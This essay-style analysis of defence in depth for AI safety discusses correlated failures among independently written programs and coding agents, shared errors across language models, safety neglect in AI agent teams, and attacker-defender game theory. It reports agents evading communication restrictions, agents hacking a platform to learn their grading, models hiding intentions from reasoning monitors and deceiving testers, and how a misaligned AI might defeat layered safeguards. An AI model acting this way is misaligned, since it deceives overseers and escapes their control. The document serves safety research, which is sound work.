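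Techniques with different failure modes may also fail together. A race between AI developers could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, which might defeat RLHF, and could also make companies unwilling to pay for Scientist AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a race, and each problem has an 80% chance of occurring with a race and a 5% chance without one. Each problem then occurs 20% of the time overall. If the two were independent, both would occur 4% of the time. Because a race makes both more likely, they occur together 13% of the time, assuming nothing else links them.

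A critic of the paper objected that correlations between failure modes matter little when the threat is an intelligent adversary, which could cause several failures at once. This is a good reason not to estimate the correlations from accidents alone. But an AI system that could exploit one shared weakness would still have an easier task than one that had to exploit several weaknesses together.

### Evidence from 2026

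Dung and Mai describe collusion between AI systems as a hypothesis. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe several incidents that make it more plausible in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. During tests, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions on doing so. Hundreds of agents also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. These incidents show that large groups of agents can cooperate in ways their developers never intended. They aren't quite the kind of collusion that would defeat RLAIF or debate, which would require an AI system to cooperate with another that it was supposed to judge or argue against.

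Developers might reduce this danger by using very different models to check one another. RLAIF can work even when the model giving feedback and the model receiving it start as copies, which is convenient but may make shared mistakes more likely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that among 38 language models, pairs whose ways of producing text differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers.

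Dung and Mai's judgements about deception will be hard to replace with measurements. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test. A good result could then mean either that a technique worked or that the model had learned to deceive its testers.

### Safeguards outside the model

The comparison covers only techniques that shape the AI system itself. It leaves out safeguards such as monitoring what a system does, limiting its access to computers and testing it before release. Dung and Mai consider these safeguards promising because they differ so much from the seven techniques. A monitor that blocks a dangerous action could work even if every attempt at alignment had failed.

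Using a monitor in training risks weakening it as a separate safety layer. Großmann cites evidence that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers may therefore do better to keep some monitors out of training.

Großmann also argues that a group of AI systems could be unsafe even if each one were aligned, because harm can come from how they interact with one another, with people and with institutions. Google DeepMind's plan leaves out these structural risks, and perfecting every technique in the table would not remove them.

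## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Dung and Mai had to rely on judgement to say which alignment techniques would fail together, but researchers have counted how often ordinary computer programs do. In "N-version programming", several people or teams separately write a program for the same job. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so the other versions can outvote a mistake in one. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, independently, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

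Engineers already relied on this idea in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

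All the students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and they were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have removed mistakes that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

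The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some coincidences would happen even if the programs were independent. If p₁ to p₂₇ are their failure rates, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

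Knight and Leveson calculated the chance P₁ that exactly one fails in a similar way. The chance that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, which predicts about 126 coincidences in a million inputs. To see whether luck could explain the gap between 126 and 1,255, they calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the observed number of coincidences and n is the number of inputs. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The result was 100.51.

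Programs from the two universities failed on some of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and many of these shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other people.

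### Why separate work leads to the same mistakes

Programs can fail on the same inputs without any contact between their authors if some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random half of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, which is 50 times as many.

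Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which builds on work by Eckhardt and Lee. If a and b are the chances that each program fails on a given input, then

P(both fail) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when inputs that are likely to make one program fail also tend to be likely to make the other fail. In the example it is 0.49%, almost all of the joint failure rate. It can also be negative, if the programs' methods differ so much that inputs likely to make one fail are unlikely to make the other fail. The programs would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately choosing different methods can in principle achieve this. Letting students choose their own methods did not achieve it in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

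### The critics and the reply

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, tested the programs too little and chosen too small a problem. They also said that their own experiments had used better methods and given different results.

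Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They found no evidence that the UCLA experiments had tested independence. The main UCLA experiment reported how many programs contained identical faults, but programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. On program quality, Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although that experiment may have used unusually difficult inputs.

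They also thought the UCLA specifications, one of which ran to 64 pages, fixed so many design details that programmers had less room to differ. Both sides used students, and their programs were small by industry standards.

The best answer to the critics was a separate experiment led by NASA, which tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. One of the critics was on the team that reported it. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three programs failed about 40 times in a million, far less often than the average single program, and they never concluded that N-version programming was useless. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million.

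That difference matters most for systems that need to be extremely reliable. US aviation rules in effect allowed critical systems about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testers would rarely see even one joint failure.

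### The same task for AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test software on their own. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 underlying models. They asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts at the 1986 specification. They then ran the 48 programs that passed 200 tests on a million random inputs.

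Again the programs did not fail independently. Two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence (z = 29.2). Changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate the correlation. Of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. They should have used the smallest circle that contains the points, which can be much smaller. If the points are almost in a line, for example, the circle through them is enormous.

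Comparing 429 coincidences with 1,255 might suggest that AI agents are more independent than students, but a coincidence counts once however many programs fail. The published counts suggest that 18 of the agents' programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. Counting shared failures for each pair of programs gives a very different picture:

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
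| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | About 18 |
| Average failures shared by a pair, per million inputs | 13 | About 57 |
| Average failures of a three-program vote, per million inputs | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' individually, but worse when three of them voted. Voting cut the average number of failures by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs but only 3 for the agents'. Most of the agents' improvement came from outvoting a single bad program that failed 10,469 times, so even the factor of 3 overstates how well voting dealt with the agents' common circle mistake. Whenever two of the three programs shared that mistake, the vote failed on all 419 inputs.

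Ron and colleagues are more positive about voting. They point out that 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, and that AI can produce extra versions cheaply. Both are good reasons to use voting for ordinary software. But the experiment covers only one problem, and each combination produced only one program, so another run could give quite different numbers.

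### The beta-factor method

Engineers often can't list every reason why two components might fail together. The beta-factor method gets around this by assuming that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called beta (β), comes from a common cause that disables all of them. The rest are independent. If each of two components fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately

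βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose two safety layers each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, they fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, they fail together about 0.11% of the time (0.1% from shared failures plus 0.0081% from independent failures that coincide), about eleven times as often.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
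|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

Adding layers cannot bring the failure rate below βq. If a tenth of failures are shared, a third layer lowers the risk by only about 7%, while halving the shared fraction lowers it by about 45%. This difference supports Dung and Mai's preference for techniques with unusual failure modes.

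The two programming experiments give a rough idea of how large beta can be. An average pair of students' programs shared 13 failures out of 702, or about 2%. An average pair of the agents' programs shared about 57 out of 387, or 15%. Pairs differed widely from these averages, and the values may not apply to AI safeguards. But even at the students' 2%, a pair failed together about 36 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

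The method is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables everything, whereas alignment techniques with a shared failure mode don't always fail together. A planner with no better information can still use it to work out how quickly the benefit of redundancy disappears and how small the shared fraction must be for a safety plan to succeed.

### Shared errors among language models

AI companies increasingly use one language model to check another, which helps only if the second model detects the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or basic architecture, and between more accurate models. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who similarly found that models' errors become more alike as the models become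 more capable.

Part of this trend may come from the questions rather than from how the models reason. Good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are mostly on hard questions or ones with a tempting wrong answer, which other good models also get wrong. Tieman and Markou try to separate the two explanations by comparing how often a pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often the remaining models do so on the same questions. Agreement above that baseline is better evidence than raw agreement that the two models are unusually similar.

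Better models can fail together less often even when their errors overlap more. Suppose two older models are each wrong 20% of the time, and the second repeats half of the first one's errors. Two newer models are each wrong 5% of the time, and the second repeats 80% of the first one's errors. The older pair makes the same error 10% of the time, and the newer pair only 4%. But the second older model could catch half of the first one's errors, while the second newer model could catch only a fifth. As models improve, people may therefore gain less from asking a second one.

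Voting among many models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some agreement on wrong answers is inevitable when there are only a few options. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote's lower score may partly reflect that it gives weak models the same weight as strong ones.

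Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The result held up when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is also expected, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

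Ghanem proposes a test for a model that checks another model's work. Researchers measure how often the checker misses flaws that the first model made, then divide by how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. If the checker misses 20% of the first model's flaws but 5% of the unrelated ones, the ratio is 4, and testing it only on unrelated flaws would understate its miss rate on the first model's work by a factor of four.

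A different kind of checker may do better than another language model. Ghanem recommends tools such as mathematical proofs of a program's correctness, which don't share a model's blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover. But someone still has to specify what the program should do, and these tools can't help if that specification is wrong, because the program may meet it exactly.

### How redundancy can make people less careful

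Unlike programs running side by side, people are aware of one another. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length.

An extra component can cause a common failure. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others. Suppose, unrealistically, that each engine fails on 10% of flights, that 40% of those failures bring down the plane, and that the plane can otherwise fly as long as one engine works. A plane with one engine would be lost on 10% of flights, one with two engines on 8.2%, and one with three on 11.5%, so two is the best number. The beta-factor method leaves this out because it assumes that adding components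 doesn't change the common cause. An extra guard who secretly works with the attackers is dangerous in the same way.

Another is "social shirking", in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which was apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. The crash shows that 100 reviewers can provide far fewer than 100 independent checks, though it doesn't prove that fewer reviewers would have caught the mistake.

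Sagan's last reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup exists. He thinks this explains the Challenger launch, since the managers who approved it trusted the second O-ring. He also cites research that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away.

How much shirking matters depends on how quickly people's effort falls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines Sagan's model, in which one guard stops an attack 75% of the time and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with models in which each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one stops the attack is:

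| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies by 0.85 | Each multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are useless, which is hard to believe, since many sites use more than that. Bunn adds that each guard could perform better in a larger force. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were so outgunned, and a larger force might be more willing to fight. It would also have enough people to require two guards for every critical task. Bunn recommends mock attacks to find out how size affects performance, because theory alone can't settle the question.

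### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

AI agents working in teams can neglect safety in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. The study tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

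One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so they couldn't do both and had to choose how far to favour safety over savings. The other programming task was to write a news recommender that attracted many views without spreading misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false.

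Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did, but the size of the gap was unpredictable. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and one point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another task.

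Srinivasan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts to look for the cause. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, so they discovered fewer of its dangers. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

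This is good but not conclusive evidence of diffusion of responsibility. The researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, and the model that labelled them was given the outcome of each run. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried adding more checks, but none consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. They tested separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and reviews by the manager, each with and without special safety instructions. They also tested a group chat, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

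Having the manager appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work raised the share by 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious, since they didn't test more often. Using both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks. However, it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

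The remedies also worked in a different setting, where teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

A safety lead corrects neglect, but probably not errors that the agents share. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so a lead that carefully tests the whole program may still miss a mistake that the model tends to make. A lead that runs on a different model might help with both problems, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams that mixed models.

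## Defending series and parallel systems against an attacker who chooses

The students' programs and the AI teams failed without being attacked. But a terrorist or a hostile AI system can look for the easiest safeguard to get past, and look again whenever someone strengthens that one. Bier and Abhichandani (2003), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, argue that this makes risk management a game theory problem, because the best defence depends on how the attacker will respond to it.

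*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004; journal version 2007) works out that response for systems with both series and parallel parts. In its model, a defender spends a fixed budget on making components more expensive to attack. The attacker sees the result, then attacks the components one at a time in the order that costs least on average, stopping once the system is destroyed or clearly can't be. The defender tries to maximize that average cost, hoping to make an attack too expensive for anyone.

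### The attacker's order

Azaiez and Bier took their mathematics from the problem of a technician who pays for each test to find out whether a machine works. The technician starts with parts that are cheap to test and likely to give the answer on their own. In a series machine these are the parts likely to be broken, since one broken part stops the machine, and in a parallel machine they are the parts likely to work, since one working part is enough to run it.

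An attacker also wants to keep the expected cost low. Suppose a series system has two components, so that destroying either one destroys the system. Each costs 10 to attack, and attacks succeed 50% of the time on one and 20% of the time on the other. An attacker who starts with the more fragile component needs a second attack only half the time, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. Starting with the sturdier component raises the expected cost to 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18.

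In a parallel system, the attacker has to destroy both components and, in the model, can attack each only once, so a single failed attack ends the attempt. Suppose the components survive attacks 80% and 50% of the time, and each attack again costs 10. Starting with the more robust component costs 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 on average, while starting with the fragile one costs 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. Starting with the more robust one is cheaper because the first attack is more likely to fail, in which case the attacker doesn't pay for a second.

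Under the general rule, the attacker ranks components by a ratio and attacks the one with the lowest ratio first. In a series system, the ratio is the cost of attacking a component divided by the chance that the attack succeeds. In a parallel system, it is the cost divided by the chance that the component survives.

### Where the defender should spend

Suppose each unit of money spent on a component adds one unit to the cost of attacking it. Azaiez and Bier prove that the defender of either a series or a parallel system should then raise the lowest ratios first, as in Elga and colleagues' rule for independent extinction risks.

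In the series example, the ratios start at 20 and 50. The defender should spend the first 15 units on the fragile component, which raises its attack cost to 25 and its ratio to 50. The defender should then divide any further money 5 to 2, in proportion to the chances that the attacks succeed. In the parallel example, the ratios start at 12.5 and 20. The defender should spend the first 6 units on the more robust component and divide any further money 8 to 5 in its favour.

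| Spending | Expected attack cost, series (budget 15) | Expected attack cost, parallel (budget 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 12 |
| All on the attacker's first target | 30 | 18 |
| Half on each component | 26.25 | 15.6 |
| All on the other component | 22.5 | 13.2 |

When chance alone decided which layers failed, the best allocation under linear returns was to put everything into one layer of a parallel system. That is no longer true here because the attacker can choose which component to attack first. Once the robust component has received its 6 units, spending another unit on it makes the fragile component the better starting point. The attacker then reaches the robust component only half the time, so the extra unit adds 0.5 to the expected cost. Splitting that unit 8 to 5 between the robust and fragile components adds about 0.69.

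This spending works only by deterrence, because the chance that a full attack succeeds stays at 60% for the series system and 10% for the parallel one. In the parallel example, before any spending, an attacker who weighs the cost against the expected gain would go ahead if success were worth more than 12/0.1, or 120. Spending 6 on the robust component raises that threshold to 180, while spending it on the fragile one raises it only to 132. In the series example, the attacker can give up after one failed attack, so the threshold is the lowest ratio of attack cost to chance of success among the components. The best use of 15 units raises it from 20 to 50, while spending them on the sturdier component leaves it at 20.

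Defending the robust component first helps less against an attacker who is confident of winning. Destroying both parallel components takes 26 units in total, wherever the defender put the 6 units. The advantage comes from making failed attacks use up more resources, so it deters attackers who are unsure of success much more than those who have good reason to expect it.

### Two routes with two layers each

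Azaiez and Bier extend the rule to nested systems by treating each group of components as a single component, with its own expected attack cost and chance of failing. Suppose there are two routes to catastrophe, each with two layers that cost 10 apiece to attack. The layers on route A survive attacks 80% and 50% of the time, and those on route B survive 90% and 50%.

| | Expected cost of attacking the route | Chance that the attack succeeds | Ratio |
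|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 12 | 10% | 120 |
| Route B | 11 | 5% | 220 |

The routes are in series, so the attacker starts with A, which has the lower ratio. The layers on each route are in parallel, so within A the attacker starts with the stronger layer. If the attack on A fails, the attacker tries B. The expected cost of the whole attack is 12 + 0.9 × 11 = 21.9.

According to their theorem, the defender should spend on the most attractive layer of the most attractive route. The first 6 units are therefore best spent on A's stronger layer, which raises the expected cost of the whole attack to 27.9.

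After that, the theorem's recommendation is slightly wrong. Route A's ratio is now 180, still below B's 220, so under the theorem the next money should also go to A, divided between its two layers. With a budget of 10, this brings the expected cost to about 30.7. Putting the last 4 units into B's stronger layer instead would bring it to 18 + 0.9 × 15, or 31.5.

The theorem, whose proof Azaiez and Bier omit, fails here because it doesn't account for how returns change within a route. Once A's two layers are equally strong, another unit spent on A adds only 0.69 to the expected cost. A unit spent on B's stronger layer still adds a full unit to the cost of attacking B, and the attacker reaches B 90% of the time. The loss is small in this example, but a planner with a nested system should calculate the expected cost of each option directly.

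Ünlüyurt and Boros (2009), in *A note on "optimal resource allocation for security in reliability systems"*, found a different error, in the rule for the order of attacks. The rule assumes that the attacker finishes with one group before starting another. They showed that the testing results underlying it are incorrect for series-parallel systems in general. Boros and Unluyurt (1999), in *Sequential Testing of Series-Parallel Systems of Small Depth*, had already given examples in which finishing one group first isn't the cheapest strategy.

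The rule holds for two levels of nesting, so the attacker's order in the example with routes A and B is correct. It can fail with three levels, which arise whenever a layer has its own components in series, such as an alarm and a person who has to act on it. *Sequential Testing of Series Parallel Systems* (Işık, 2013) gives an example with five components that each cost 1 to test. Following the rule costs 3.035 on average, while a strategy that switches between groups costs 2.993, about 1.4% less. Işık also cites a construction in which the gap can be arbitrarily large. A defender who trusts the rule in such a system will overestimate what an attack costs. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field, describes optimal methods for two-level systems, and for three-level systems only if all the components are identical.

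### What the model assumes

The model's three main assumptions are that attacks on different components succeed or fail independently, that the attacker knows about every defence before starting, and that defensive spending raises the cost of an attack without making it less likely to succeed.

Azaiez and Bier argue that the second assumption is cautious, since an attacker who knows less will pay at least as much on average. They offer two readings of the third. An attacker might have to remove extra security devices one after another, or might respond to better defences by working harder until the chance of success returns to its original level. They acknowledge that the model could recommend wasteful spending that raises the cost of an attack far beyond what any real attacker could pay.

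They also assume that money is equally effective on every component. If a moderately attractive component is much cheaper to protect than the most attractive one, it may be better to protect it first. The attacker in the model never gives up while success is possible and never returns to a component after moving on. Repeated attempts on a component fit the model only if they are consecutive, in which case the planner can treat them as one attack with a combined cost and chance of success.

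| Assumption | Human misuser | Misaligned AI | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | Reasonable for very different safeguards | Doubtful | Reasonable without a common cause |
| Full knowledge of the defences | Usually too pessimistic | More plausible | Irrelevant |
| Spending raises only the cost | Partly true | Mostly false | Irrelevant |

Human misusers fit the model best. They have limited money, time and skill, and Azaiez and Bier count a higher risk of capture as part of the cost of an attack. Vetting users, for example, makes dangerous help slower and riskier to obtain. But many safeguards against misuse also lower the chance of success, as when a DNA supplier rejects an order. And a misuser deterred by one AI developer's safeguards may just go to another developer.

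A misaligned AI system is more likely to know the defences against it, especially if it has read published descriptions of them or helped to build them. The assumption about cost fits such a system badly. Azaiez and Bier suggest that when attacks cost almost nothing, as some computer attacks do, it makes more sense to treat defensive spending as lowering an attack's chance of success. An AI system that can run many copies of itself may be in that position. Detection is an important exception, because the system loses a great deal if a failed attempt leads people to shut it down. The assumption that safeguards fail independently is also doubtful, since a capable system could deliberately cause several to fail at once.

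Accidents, including harm that an AI system causes without intending to, don't fit the model. Nobody chooses the order in which components fail, and making an attack harder does not prevent an innocent mistake.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found that a defender facing chance risks should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, but one facing a strategic attacker should spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

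Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of damage at one site and 80 at another. Each unit of money spent on the first site reduces the damage there by 1, each unit spent on the second reduces it by 2, and the budget is 35 units.

| Spending | Damage at each site | Average if chance picks a site | Damage if an attacker picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 on the second site | 100 and 10 | 55 | 100 |
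| 30 on the first, 5 on the second | 70 and 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first plan does better on average unless the chance that the disaster is deliberate is above one in three. For AI, a planner has to judge that chance separately for each route to disaster, because an accidental military escalation and a deliberate seizure of power call for different plans even if they are equally likely.

### Many weak layers against a strong attacker

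In these examples, each layer is equally reliable against every attacker. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this assumption. An intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target its weakest point. Above some level of ability, it may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. OscarD gives the example of state hackers facing consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software. Adding more such products wouldn't stop them, so one highly secure layer would be better.

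Suppose a budget can pay for either five weak layers or one strong one. Each weak layer stops an ordinary attacker 50% of the time but a strong attacker only 5% of the time, and the strong layer stops either of them 90% of the time. If the layers are otherwise independent, the results are:

| | Ordinary attacker gets through | Strong attacker gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Five weak layers | 3.1% | 77.4% |
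| One strong layer | 10% | 10% |

The strong layer is the better choice if there is more than about a 9% chance that the attacker is strong. Testing the weak layers against ordinary attackers would make them look much safer than the strong one.

One commenter, Chris Leong, compared weak layers to six children standing in a line to stop a tank. Another, zeshen, objected that safety engineers use defence in depth because even a very good barrier sometimes fails, not to justify weaker barriers. OscarD replied that limited resources still force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Adding a layer helps if the others stay as strong, but under a fixed budget it usually takes resources from them.

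OscarD mentions other drawbacks of layers. A system with more parts is harder to analyse, and the parts can interfere with one another. A single researcher may achieve more by concentrating on one layer, and some layers achieve much more than others with the same resources. OscarD suggests that the world might have done better early in the Covid-19 pandemic by putting more resources into testing and approving vaccines faster, instead of relying on so many other measures.

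The post also gives reasons to favour layers. They let people with different skills contribute, and even a weak layer may delay an attacker or reveal that an attack is happening. People are bad at proving that any single defence is secure. Suppose the strong layer in the example has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it useless. It then lets through 28% of attackers on average, and is the better choice only if the attacker is strong more than about a third of the time.

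OscarD thinks the argument matters for AI because the adversary may be a superhuman system or a powerful state. To show that a superintelligent AI is aligned, OscarD would prefer one strong argument that is easy to check over many vaguer ones, but admits that a strong argument is hard to find and might contain unnoticed mistakes. OscarD also worries that researchers will build many minor safeguards because the main problem seems too hard. The post doesn't ask anyone to change what they work on. Its argument is weaker for misuse by ordinary criminals, because few of them could defeat every layer.

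### Protecting the whole system as well as its parts

Layers do much better in some models of attack and defence. Hausken (2008), in *Strategic defense and attack for reliability systems*, found that a defender whose system has groups of parallel components connected in series benefits most from having infinitely many components in each group. Hausken (2014), in *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets*, considers a defender who can protect assets both individually and with an outer, "overarching" layer, such as border security, counterintelligence or public-health measures, where an attacker has to breach both. Under what Hausken considers reasonable assumptions, the defender prefers two layers of protection and the attacker prefers one.

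One of those assumptions is that "contest intensity", which measures how strongly the outcome depends on each side's effort, is no higher than one. A common formula for the chance that an attacker breaks through a layer is

Tᵐ / (Tᵐ + tᵐ)

where T is the attacker's effort, t is the defender's effort and m is the contest intensity. Suppose both sides have the same total effort and the defender divides it equally among the layers. If the attacker also has to divide effort equally, each layer is an even contest, so more layers help a lot. But if the attacker can use its full strength against every layer, the answer depends on m:

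| Chance that the attacker breaks every layer | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has to divide its effort | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Attacker reuses its full effort, m = 1 | 50% | 44% | 42% |
| Attacker reuses its full effort, m = 2 | 50% | 64% | 73% |

This helps explain why OscarD and Hausken reach such different conclusions. An attacker who must breach a second layer has less money and equipment left for the first, but skill and intelligence aren't used up in the same way. A misuser with few resources is probably closer to the first row of the table, and a highly capable AI system closer to the last.

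Nobody knows what value of m would be realistic for AI safeguards. Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025) review this kind of research in *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*. They conclude that traditional reliability measures are inadequate against intelligent adversaries, but that combining the game-theoretic models with real data is still difficult.

The best balance between inner and outer protection also depends on the system's structure. Hausken (2013), in *Combined Series and Parallel Systems Subject to Individual Versus Overarching Defense and Attack*, found that as a series system gains components, spending should shift towards the outer layer. In a parallel system, spending should shift towards the individual components, probably because the attacker has to break all of them.

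An example with many routes illustrates the result for series systems. Suppose an attacker has time to try only one of twenty routes and must first get past an outer barrier that fails half the time. Once past it, an attempt on any route succeeds 10% of the time, so the attacker's overall chance of success is 5%. Halving the risk on one route leaves that chance at 5%, because the attacker picks another. Halving the outer barrier's failure probability lowers it to 2.5%, which would otherwise require halving the risk on all twenty routes.

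## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the eight cases has its own mix of series and parallel structure, and its advice depends on a different assumption:

| Case | Structure | Advice on dividing effort | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent extinction risks | Series | Fund the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to addressability | Returns are linear |
| The AGI contest entry | Series | Spend more on catastrophes that don't involve loss of control | The entrants judged correctly how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control |
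| Prevention, response and resilience | Parallel | Strengthen the layer whose failure probability is cheapest to halve | Strengthening one layer doesn't weaken another |
| Four survival stories | Parallel, with a long series inside oversight | Work on the stories that are most plausible and easiest to influence | People can judge how well a layer would work after the others had failed |
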